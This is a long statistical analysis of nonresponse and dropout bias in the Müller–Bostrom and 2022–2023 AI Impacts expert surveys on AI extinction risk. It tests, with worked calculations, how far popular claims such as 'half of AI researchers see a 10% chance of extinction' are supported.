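The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Can't Do*, was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He replied to the survey, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He added that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the questionnaire was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom had feared that people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea would be less likely to answer, and they published his reply, with his permission, as typical of this problem.

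Dreyfus refused to take part because of his opinion of the subject, which would also have shaped his answer. Giving more weight to other philosophers' answers doesn't make up for his missing one if those who share his view also refused.

Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid this. They kept the survey to four main questions and coined the term HLMI because words like "singularity" would have linked the survey to one camp. Their letter to the most-cited authors asked them to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But the letter also said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and a sceptic could easily guess from that title where Müller and Bostrom stood.

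Some sceptics did answer the survey. About 18 percent of respondents ticked a box saying that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, and 28 people said the chance of HLMI would never reach 90 percent. The averages exclude "never" answers, so the published dates for a 90 percent chance leave out those 28 people.

If more people like Dreyfus had answered, the expected dates would probably have been later. The effect on the 18 percent is harder to guess, because respondents had to assume that HLMI exists, and someone who thinks it impossible could still consider it dangerous. One refusal doesn't show how common such refusals are, but there is at least one later case. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the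 questions.

### Three answers from 28 people

Müller and Bostrom then tried to find out what the nonrespondents thought. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help to measure bias. One philosophy attendee and two of the most-cited authors replied. The table compares their expected dates for HLMI with those of the earlier respondents in each group.

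| Late respondents, compared with | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference (1 person), group mean | 12 years earlier | 9 years earlier | 2 years earlier |
| Philosophy conference (1 person), group median | 8 years later | 55 years later | 169 years later |
| Most-cited authors (2 people), group mean | 19 years earlier | 47 years earlier | 138 years earlier |
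| Most-cited authors (2 people), group median | 9 years earlier | 25 years earlier | 40 years earlier |

If sceptics were avoiding the survey, the late respondents should have given later dates than the original respondents. The two late respondents among the most-cited authors gave much earlier dates, and the philosophy attendee's dates were earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. The philosophy figures contain a small error. The differences from the mean and the median should both give this one person's date, but for a 50 percent chance they give 2083 and 2103. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that sceptics were avoiding the survey, though they warned that such a small sample "forbids confident judgment".

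It is hard to conclude anything from three answers. Even if 70 percent of the most-cited authors who hadn't answered expected HLMI later than their group's median, which would be a serious bias, two of them picked at random would both give earlier dates 9 percent of the time. The means are no more informative. The most-cited authors' answers for the 50 percent date had a standard deviation of 110 years, so the average of two random answers would typically miss the group's mean by about 78 years, which is more than the observed gap of 47 years.

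The three who replied weren't a random sample of nonrespondents either. Müller and Bostrom chose the 28 at random, but 25 of them still didn't answer, and those who answered under pressure may differ from those who didn't. Someone as hostile to the survey as Dreyfus, for example, would presumably not have answered.

The follow-up also left out the Greek association, because Müller and Bostrom didn't know which members had replied. The association accounted for 224 of the 379 nonrespondents. The published comparison covers only the dates for HLMI, so it offers no evidence on whether nonrespondents would have given a lower chance of catastrophe.

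### What a useful follow-up would need

Following up a random sample of nonrespondents is sound when most of the sample answers. It estimates the average opinion of the people who didn't respond, which is the unknown term in the bias formula. Among the most-cited authors, 29 percent responded, and their average was 8 percent. If a follow-up found an average of 4 percent among the others, the estimate for the whole group would be about 5 percent. If it found 12 percent, the estimate would be about 11 percent. The follow-up average has 71 percent of the weight in this estimate, so the follow-up has to be more reliable than the original survey.

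If Müller and Bostrom had picked 100 of their 379 nonrespondents and persuaded 80 to answer, they could have estimated the share of nonrespondents who hold some view to within about 11 points. Nonrespondents were 69 percent of the people invited, so this would add about 8 points of uncertainty to the overall result. Because 20 of the 100 would still have refused, the worst-case bounds would be 14 points apart (0.69 × 0.2). At the 3-in-28 response rate of their actual follow-up, the bounds would be 62 points apart, only slightly less than the 69 points with no follow-up.

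Getting 80 percent of reluctant people to answer is difficult, but organisers can spend far more per person on a group of 100 than on everyone they invited. They could phone, pay well, and ask only the one question that the public claim depends on. A neutral researcher could make the call, in case people objected to the original sponsor. Since a phone call might change the answers, the organisers should also phone some of the original respondents and ask them the same short question. They also need to know who has already replied, so they can't use an anonymous mailing list.

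AI Impacts later used an easier method, comparing respondents with nonrespondents on facts already on record, but such records rarely include opinions about AI risk.

### How others cited the results

Bostrom presented the survey more carefully in *Superintelligence* than most later coverage did. He listed each group's dates beside the combined ones, showed the most-cited authors' answers on catastrophe separately, and warned that small samples and selection biases ruled out any strong conclusion. In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he described it as a survey of "some of the world's leading A.I. experts". Of the 170 respondents, 29 fit that description well.

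News coverage that year also mistook the average probability that respondents gave to catastrophe for the share of respondents who expected it. Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’* (2015) reported that about 18 percent of experts believed this. *The Epoch Times*, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* (2015), made the same mistake and called all 170 respondents leading experts. An average of 18 percent could mean that everyone gave 18 percent, or that 18 percent of respondents were certain of catastrophe and the rest gave it no chance.

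Naked Security said that even if all the nonrespondents had been optimists, one in twenty experts would still expect disaster. The arithmetic for this worst-case bound is right (0.31 × 18% is 5.6%), but the result is the average probability of disaster, not the proportion of experts who expect it.

Some writers who took the danger seriously used the lower figure. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave only the 8 percent figure from the most-cited authors in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Two years later the AI researcher Oren Etzioni challenged Bostrom's use of the survey. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely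 bad outcome. That is a fair use of the best group in the survey, but only 29 of the 100 people invited in that group responded, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

The survey's average of an 8 percent chance of catastrophe is the better figure for leading technical researchers, though most of them didn't answer. The survey doesn't support the claim that AI experts in general saw an 18 percent chance. Müller and Bostrom's more modest conclusion, that the risk was large enough to justify research into it, is much harder to overturn. If all 71 authors who didn't answer had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the average for the 100 would still be 2.3 percent.

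## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction

Several prominent talks and articles in 2023 included the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim comes from a 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which about half of the people who answered one question gave a figure that high. The people who answered were a small fraction of the authors at two conferences, and more than a quarter of those who started the survey left before the end. The share of all the authors who would have given a figure that high was probably between a third and a half.

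### The question behind the claim

AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and randomly divided them between its own survey and one run by other researchers. It then emailed those whose addresses it could find, about 4,271 people. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 people responded between June and August 2022, some only partially, for a response rate of 17 percent.

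Three of the questions dealt with catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives the number of answers to each.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: how likely is it that the long-run effect of HLMI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 559 | 5% | 48% |
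| Extinction: how likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| Control: how likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the same outcome? | 162 | 10% | About half |

HLMI here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. AI Impacts planned to ask all participants about HLMI's overall impact, telling them to assume that it will exist. It gave the extinction and control questions to separate random subsets.

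The answers to those two questions are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because the second includes the first, but its median estimate was twice as high. AI Impacts suggests that this could be chance, since different people answered each question, or that the more specific scenario seemed more plausible. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* adds that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. If most people answer in round numbers, a few different respondents could move the median from one to the other.

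The public claim matches the control question best. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a 2023 fact-check for the website Warp News, Sundin counted 81 of 162 answers at 10 percent or more. The published median of 10 percent suggests the exact count was slightly higher.

### How respondents became "AI researchers"

AI Impacts wrote that 48 percent "of respondents" saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The news anchor Lester Holt was also careful to limit the figure to the survey when he interviewed Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology. According to the transcript *Video Link*, he referred to a survey in which "nearly half" of the researchers gave that answer.

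Harris and Raskin dropped the reference to respondents in their talk "The AI Dilemma". According to The Singju Post's transcript, they said that "50% of AI researchers believe" there is at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. They then compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who made it see a 10 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone. The Center for Humane Technology repeated the claim as the first of the talk's "major takeaways". It had presented the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

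The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote an essay with them for *The New York Times* that March. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, opened with the same plane analogy and cited a survey of "over 700" academics and researchers. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) quotes the sentence about the survey, which attributes the view to "half of those surveyed" and includes severe disempowerment as well as extinction. That wording is better than the talk's, but it suggests that more than 700 people answered the question, when only 162 did. It also leaves out the inability to control AI, so it describes the extinction question, on which fewer than half of respondents gave 10 percent or more.

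In April the physicist Max Tegmark broadened the claim further in an essay for *TIME*, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He attributed the view to "half of AI researchers" and later to "half of all AI researchers". He mentioned only extinction, not disempowerment, and compared the researchers to astronomers who see an asteroid coming.

There is less evidence that the claim reached legislatures. AI Impacts listed ten notable works that had cited the survey by May 2023. Half were in *The New York Times*, and none was legislative testimony. But the list is incomplete, since it leaves out Tegmark's essay.

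### Random assignment is different from nonresponse

Sundin's main objection was that the control question had a response rate of only 4 percent, because 162 people answered it out of 4,271 invited. But dividing by everyone invited counts people who never got the question as people who declined to answer it. AI Impacts chose at random who would see the control question, so it could ask about more topics without making the survey longer, and some people got the extinction question instead.

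Assigning questions at random adds noise but no bias. If a computer picks 200 of 1,000 survey takers to answer a question, the 200 will have about the same mix of opinions as the 1,000, apart from chance differences. The smaller sample does widen the margin of error, which is about 8 points for the 162 answers to the control question and 4 points for the 559 answers on overall impact. Asking everyone the control question would have given AI Impacts a more precise estimate of the views of the same self-selected group.

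But the response rate for the control question was lower than 17 percent, because the question came at the end of the survey and many people had left by then. Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents finished, so the response rate for this question was roughly 12.5 percent of the people invited.

Sundin was right that authors at two conferences don't represent all AI researchers, that 700 people hadn't answered the question, and that advocates had picked the question with the higher median. He was also right that 110 people gave at least a 50 percent chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 50 people for an extremely bad one. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't contradict the claim, because someone can expect AI to go well and still see a 10 percent chance of disaster. Sundin also pointed readers to Professor Melanie Mitchell's fact-check of the same claim.

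### The people who left early

The 202 people who started the survey but didn't finish are a more serious problem than random assignment. Suppose all of them were less worried than everyone who finished. If all 738 people stood in a line from least to most worried, the median would be at about the 369th person. The first 202 places would belong to the people who left, so the median would fall on the 167th of the 536 finishers:

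(369 − 202) ÷ 536 = 0.31

In the worst case, the median for everyone who started the survey is therefore at about the 31st percentile of those who finished. When asked about AI's overall impact, 25 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero and the median was 5 percent, so the 31st percentile is above zero but no higher than 5 percent. These figures come from the 559 people who answered that question, slightly more than finished the survey. Using 559 in the calculation moves the position to the 34th percentile, which is in the same range.

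The claim about "half" is easier to overturn. If half of the finishers gave at least 10 percent on the control question and none of the people who left would have done so, the share among everyone who started is

0.5 × 536 ÷ 738 = 36 percent

The overall-impact question gives the same result, since 48 percent of 559 is also about 268 people. In the worst case, accounting for people who left the survey early lowers the share from about half to just over a third. This figure does not account for people who ignored the invitation.

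That worst case would require every worried person to finish and 43 percent of the others to leave. This is unlikely, given where in the questionnaire people left. The version AI Impacts published has seven numbered parts. It opens with a neutral introduction about "progress in artificial intelligence" and asks first about the timing of HLMI, then about whether AI could speed up technological progress. The overall-impact question, the first to mention extinction, is in part 3. The extinction and control questions come after part 6, just before the questions about respondents' backgrounds.

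Most of the people who dropped out had left by part 3. The overall-impact question was answered by 559 people, 179 fewer than started the survey and 23 more than finished it. Grace and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the people who saw each question answered it. If that holds here, at most about 62 people saw the overall-impact question and didn't answer, so at least 117 had left before extinction came up. Few people seem to have left because of the later questions about AI safety.

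These early departures could still cause bias if sceptics quit over the opening questions about when HLMI will arrive. Others may just have run out of time, since the survey took about 15 minutes by AI Impacts' estimate.

The next survey, in 2023, offers a rough check on the bias because 95 percent of respondents finished it. On the control question, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, about the same as in 2022. If early dropouts had badly inflated the 2022 share, the 2023 share should have been lower. But on the overall impact question, the share fell from 48 to 38 percent. Neither comparison is conclusive, because researchers' opinions may have changed between the surveys and the 2023 survey covered more conferences.

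### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the surveys, answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She explains that most people who didn't answer a question had never received it, and she blames some of the confusion on the short write-up of the 2022 survey. She is right that questions were assigned at random, but her argument that few people dropped out uses the 2023 figures. She calculates that even if everyone who left that year was among the least worried, the median would still be 5 percent. The same calculation for 2022 allows for a lower median, because the share of respondents who left early was more than five times as large.

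Grace addresses nonresponse by pointing out that the invitations didn't mention risk. In 2022 she also tried versions with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. All the logo combinations got response rates of 8 to 9 percent before reminders. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. Similar response rates also don't show that the same kinds of people responded.

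Grace accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions. Based on a tiny informal poll, she says this could explain around 10 percent of nonrespondents, though she thinks the real figure is lower. In the 2022 survey, 10 percent of nonrespondents would be about 353 people. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent, and the other nonrespondents had the same views as respondents, the share giving at least 10 percent would fall from 48 to 44 percent.

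Grace's strongest evidence comes from 2023 respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent, so people with a long-standing interest in AI risk can't be responsible for that median. This doesn't show what people who ignored the email think, and some may have ignored it because they dislike this kind of survey. The 5 percent median Grace is defending is also a different claim from the one that spread in 2023, because it doesn't require half of researchers to give 10 percent or more.

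### Is the claim true?

Tegmark and the Center for Humane Technology worded the claim more strongly than the evidence supports. About half of the machine-learning authors who answered a 2022 survey question saw at least a 10 percent chance that losing control of AI would lead to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges in its FAQ that it isn't clear how much of that probability respondents assigned to literal extinction.

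The worst-case bounds are too wide to show whether half of all 4,271 authors held this view. About 268 gave at least 10 percent on the question about overall impact. If nobody who left that question unanswered shared their view, the true share was 6 percent, and if everybody who left it unanswered did, the true share was 93 percent.

The relative response rate, k, gives a more useful range. Here, authors who ignored the invitation and those who left early both count as not answering. If worried authors were 1.3 times as likely to answer as others, which is about the effect of topic interest in the 2004 experiment, the observed 48 percent would imply a true share of 42 percent. If they were twice as likely to answer, the true share would be 32 percent. It could also be higher than 48 percent if worried authors were less likely to answer than others, but there is little evidence for that.

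The claim of "half" would be wrong if worried authors were even slightly more likely than others to answer the survey. The claim that a large minority saw a serious risk is much more robust. Worried authors would have to be about 2.8 times as likely as the others to answer for their true share to be below a quarter, and more than 8 times as likely for it to be below a tenth.

Tegmark's argument doesn't depend on the share of researchers being as high as half, since an asteroid that a third of astronomers thought had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity would also justify an urgent response. But it does depend on AI researchers being able to estimate the danger about as well as astronomers can, and a higher response rate wouldn't make them any better at it. Grace herself warns that experts' predictions about AI are often inconsistent and unreliable.

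## The 2023 AI Impacts survey and the researchers who did not answer

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated its survey with a much longer mailing list and offered everyone $50 to take part. About 15 percent of the researchers it contacted answered. The median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level outcome from AI at 5 percent on three questions and at 10 percent on a fourth. If people who gave at least 5 percent were 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true median would be below 5 percent on at least one of those questions. A difference of that size is plausible. The finding that a large minority saw at least a 10 percent chance would hold even if the difference were much bigger.

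### From 20,066 addresses to 2,650 finished surveys

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. Grace and colleagues report the survey's results.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts found an address | 20,066 | – |
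| The address worked | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14.4% |

The published response rate of 15 percent counts anyone who answered at least one question, a looser standard than in AAPOR's example. This makes little difference because 95 percent of those people finished. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), "finished" seems to mean that a person saw the last question. Dividing by all 20,066 addresses instead of only the working ones would give a response rate of 13.8 percent.

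Grace and colleagues defend the survey's response rate as normal for a large expert survey. They cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent, but only about 10 percent could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later University College London survey of AI researchers got 4 percent. These comparisons suggest that AI Impacts recruited competently, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

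Of the 15,681 people who didn't respond, 15,189 never opened the survey and 492 opened it but left without answering. Some of the 15,189 probably never saw the email, since an address counts as working if the message doesn't bounce. The rest decided from the invitation alone, so its wording matters more for nonresponse bias than the questionnaire's wording.

### The invitation, the payment and the reminders

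The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier AI Impacts surveys. It also named some of the organisers and their affiliations (Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts). Anyone who knew the earlier surveys could guess that this one would ask about human extinction.

AI Impacts argues in its methodology FAQ that few people could have known this. The linked pages don't feature extinction prominently, and only four respondents to the 2024 survey mentioned Katja Grace by name in their comments. That count is weak evidence because it leaves out anyone who deleted the email because they recognised Grace's name.

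To test whether payment would raise the response rate, AI Impacts put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing. AI Impacts estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was generous. Under leverage-salience theory, the payment should have reduced the bias.

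Larger payments might not have raised the response rate. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader suggested paying $100 to a smaller sample. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate".

The pilots could also have tested for nonresponse bias directly. The offer of payment was random, so if the paid respondents had been less worried than the unpaid ones, this would have suggested that the unpaid survey attracted worried people. But the groups were too small to show much. If 150 people had answered in the paid group and 80 in the unpaid one, the difference between their shares of worried respondents would have had a margin of error of about 13 points. A useful version would need several thousand people in each group. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it could still run a similar test by paying some people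 much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, answered researchers' questions about it and sent at least four reminders. The survey was open to most people for only ten days, from 15 to 24 October, so some who missed it were presumably just busy or away.

### Who was missing

AI Impacts drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up public information about them. It compared the two groups by gender, region, citations, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

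| Group | How AI Impacts describes its participation | Approximate response rate | Answers on risk | Effect on measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% | Same median as academics | Little or none |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% | Less extreme, both good and bad | Slightly too high |
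| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as average | 10% | Almost the same as everyone's | Little or none |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average | 13% | Higher median chance of extinction | Slightly too low |

The response rates follow from the published ratios. For industry researchers, the ratio compares respondents with nonrespondents, so each has to count in proportion to its share of the people invited:

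(0.15 × 0.61) ÷ (0.15 × 0.61 + 0.85) = 9.7 percent

The ratios are rough. Only about one in ten people in the samples were women, or roughly 25 respondents and 60 nonrespondents, so the true ratio for women could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.

These gaps in participation are large, but they have little effect on the results on risk, because the groups gave similar answers. The error from an underrepresented group is roughly its shortfall among respondents times the difference between its opinions and everyone else's, as in Pew's calculation for volunteers. Researchers from Asia, for example, gave a median answer of 10 percent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for those from Europe and North America. About 39 percent of the respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and reported where they had studied had taken their first degree in Asia. If this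 group responded at 84 percent of the average rate, it made up about 46 percent of those invited, a shortfall of 7 points. If its members were also 10 points more likely than others to see a serious risk, the survey would understate the share of worried researchers by 0.7 points.

The error for women goes the other way. If women were 9.5 percent of those invited but 6.6 percent of respondents, and were 20 percentage points less likely to see a serious risk, the survey would overstate worry by about 0.6 percentage points. The two errors nearly cancel out, but AI Impacts draws attention to the one for Asia, which suggests that an unbiased survey would have found more worry.

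The effect of seniority is less clear. Among participants with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8 percent of all participants. But the figure was 51.4 percent for those who had spent ten years or more in their current field and 48 percent for those who had spent twenty. If long-serving researchers were less likely to answer, their absence would push the results up, but only slightly. For example, if people with twenty years in the field were 10 percent of those invited and 7 percent of respondents, the increase would be about 0.3 percentage points.

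### Similar traits don't show similar opinions

Grace and colleagues found no evidence of strong participation bias in the traits they checked, but their check could hardly have detected bias that came from opinions about risk. The traits barely predict those opinions, so uneven participation across them had little effect on the results. For the same reason, worried people could be heavily overrepresented without changing the sample's mix of traits.

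At the invented conference, a quarter of the authors are worried, but 40 percent of the respondents are. If half of the worried authors and 44 percent of the others are from Asia, people from Asia would make up 45.5 percent of everyone invited and 46.4 percent of respondents. A comparison of 369 people with 589 has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so it would not detect this 0.9-point difference, even though the survey overstated worry by 15 points.

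Weighting the answers by sector, gender and region would fail in the same way. Joshua Blake, commenting on Grace's post, wanted to see such a correction but expected it to have only small effects, based on the published differences between groups. He was probably right, but small effects wouldn't be evidence that respondents and nonrespondents agree.

AI Impacts could have run a better check by looking for all 18,459 names on the public signatory lists of two widely publicised open letters about AI risk from earlier in 2023. It knew who had answered the survey because it sent each person a private link. If 4 percent of respondents and 2 percent of nonrespondents had signed, the difference would have been far too large to be chance. Signing a letter takes more conviction than giving a 5 percent probability in a survey, so the relative response rate of signatories would probably have been near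 the upper limit for worried researchers in general.

### Is the median really at least 5 percent?

The survey's most quoted result is that the median researcher saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extinction-level outcome. This result is easiest to test on the question about HLMI's overall impact, which almost everyone answered. Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 57.8 percent gave the worst outcome at least 5 points. This question is also the strictest test, because only 38 percent gave the worst outcome at least 10 points, while 41 to 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent on the three questions directly about extinction or severe disempowerment.

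For a majority this small, the threshold for k, r ÷ (1 − r), is low:

0.578 ÷ 0.422 = 1.37

So the median falls below 5 percent if researchers who would give at least 5 percent were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. The table shows how other values of k would change this result and two others.

| Result | Published share | True share if k = 0.7 | k = 1.3 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
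|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5%, overall impact | 58% | 66% | 51% | 48% | 41% | 31% |
| At least 10%, overall impact | 38% | 47% | 32% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| At least 10%, inability to control AI | 51% | 60% | 44% | 41% | 34% | 26% |

At 1.3, which is about the effect of topic interest in the 2004 experiment, the median barely stays at 5 percent. Put another way, the median would drop below 5 percent if only 48 percent of nonrespondents would have given at least 5 percent, compared with 58 percent of respondents. The new median would probably be 2 or 3 percent, since people tend to answer in round numbers.

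Grace and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote to 2,652 researchers from two of the same conferences and got 524 replies, a response rate of 20 percent. Their respondents also divided probability among five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in each of the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Concern may have dipped in 2019 and recovered, or the two organisations may have attracted slightly different people. Only 58 percent of respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more, so a small change in who answers is enough to move the median.

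The 492 people who opened the survey and left could also matter. Suppose every one of them would have given less than 5 percent. About 1,563 of the 2,704 people who answered the question gave at least 5 percent, so the share would become

1,563 ÷ (2,704 + 492) = 49 percent

That would put the median just below 5 percent, but the assumption is extreme. If only 35 of the 492 would have given at least 5 percent, the share at or above 5 percent would be back at half. AI Impacts also points out that these people could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and that extinction came up only on the third. Many had probably left by then.

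The 15,189 researchers who never opened the survey add much more uncertainty. Without assumptions about those who didn't answer the question, the true share who would give at least 5 percent could be from 8 to 94 percent.

Weaker claims are less sensitive to nonresponse bias. The value of k would have to be above 4 before the share of researchers giving at least 5 percent fell below a quarter. It would have to be about 5.5 before the share giving at least 10 percent fell below a tenth, even on the overall-impact question. Selection that strong is hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention risk.

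### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts' best argument against a large bias is that most respondents had no particular interest in the subject. When the survey asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", which the survey explained as a particular interest of theirs. Only 7.6 percent gave that answer about when HLMI would arrive.

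The 10.3 percent can't have produced the median on their own. Even if all of them gave at least 5 percent on the overall-impact question and none of them belonged in the sample, a majority of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5 percent: (57.8 − 10.3) ÷ (100 − 10.3), or 53 percent.

AI Impacts also relies on the 5 percent median among people who had given the subject little or very little thought. This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts don't explain the result, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of sceptics. A researcher who considers superintelligence a fantasy may have given it very little thought and may also delete an email about the future of AI. If many such researchers didn't respond, the low-thought group is short of sceptics too. The published median also doesn't show how close the group was to a lower one. If 52 percent of the group gave at least 5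 percent, a k of just under 1.1 would be enough to bring the median below 5 percent.

Another problem is that Grace and colleagues publish two contradictory tables on how prior thought relates to the answers on overall impact.

| Answers on overall impact | Little thought | A lot of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
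| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

If 71 percent of a group gave more than 10 percent, the group's median must be above 10, so it can't be 5. The figures for good outcomes are also inconsistent. If the median is 15 percent, at least half of the group gave more than 10, so the share can't be 41 percent. If the median is 10, at most half did, so the share can't be 68 percent. Only the 34 percent is compatible with the median next to it.

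The two tables may define the groups differently, since the one with the medians labels them only "having thought more" and "having thought less". But the 71 percent is almost certainly a mistake, because it also conflicts with the survey's main result. The groups in the first table have 621 and 1,113 members, so 34 and 71 percent of them, respectively, come to about 1,000 people. In the whole survey, only about 1,030 people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. That would leave around 30 of the 970 respondents in between, or 3 percent, even though the groups on either side of them had 34 and 71 percent.

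Answers to the extinction questions suggest a weaker relationship, with a median of 9 percent among people who had thought a lot and 5 percent among those who had thought little. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers and announced open-source code for working with them in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so anyone can recalculate the table. The code comes from Tom Adamczewski, whose report *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) is about how to combine forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones.

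The mistake changes the estimated size of the bias. People who had thought a lot made up about 41 percent of those who answered the overall-impact question. Suppose they were only 30 percent of all the researchers invited. If they were 37 points more likely to see a serious risk, as the first table implies, their overrepresentation would add about 4 points to the published share. With a gap of 10 points, it would add about 1 point.

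### Three researchers who had objections

Scientific American spoke to several critics of the survey in early 2024, including two who hadn't answered it. One was Thomas Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions. He told the magazine that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to having to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. He liked some of the questions, but he thought researchers should analyse each risk carefully instead of guessing at probabilities.

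Like Dreyfus, Dietterich refused because of his opinion of the subject, though it isn't clear what probability he would have given. AI Impacts could see who opened the survey, so people who opened it and then left, as he did, are the easiest nonrespondents to count. Even if all 492 shared his objections, they were only 3 percent of nonrespondents.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation. She said she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. Ignoring all such emails biases the results only if busy people think differently about AI. Mitchell suspected that they do, and that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. Highly cited authors did answer less often, but those who did gave much the same answers on risk as everyone else. The survey has no comparable information about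 people who are keen to be heard.

Mitchell's other complaint, that AI Impacts left out conferences on AI ethics, concerns coverage error.

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took the survey and regretted it, because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. His case shows that the results include sceptics, but it also weakens one of AI Impacts' arguments. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that if many people had avoided the survey because of its extinction questions, many others would have quit on reaching them, and hardly anyone did. But van Erven kept going even though he disliked the questions. Once people have started a 16-minute survey with a $50 reward, they may well put up with questions that would have stopped them from starting.

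Scientific American chose these people because they were critical, so they say nothing about how common their reactions were.

### How large an effect is plausible?

In the comments on Grace's post, a user called lilly argued that a 15 percent response rate made the results close to worthless as evidence of what AI researchers think, because many researchers aren't worried about AI and were less likely to open the survey. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for early work on training AI with human feedback, asked how large lilly thought this bias was.

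About 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be about 20 percent (the two-group formula gives 18). But he found a threefold effect implausible and said he would be surprised even by a twofold one. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for views on risk to affect so strongly who answered. The largest differences between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were around a factor of 1.5. Using that as a guide, he concluded that 40 percent "might really be 30% or 50%", which matches the formula for a k of 1.5 in either direction.

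He also thought that a twofold effect would raise what statisticians call the piranha problem. Many things influence whether someone answers an email, and they can't all have large, separate effects on that decision. A distant influence like a person's view of AI risk should therefore have a small effect.

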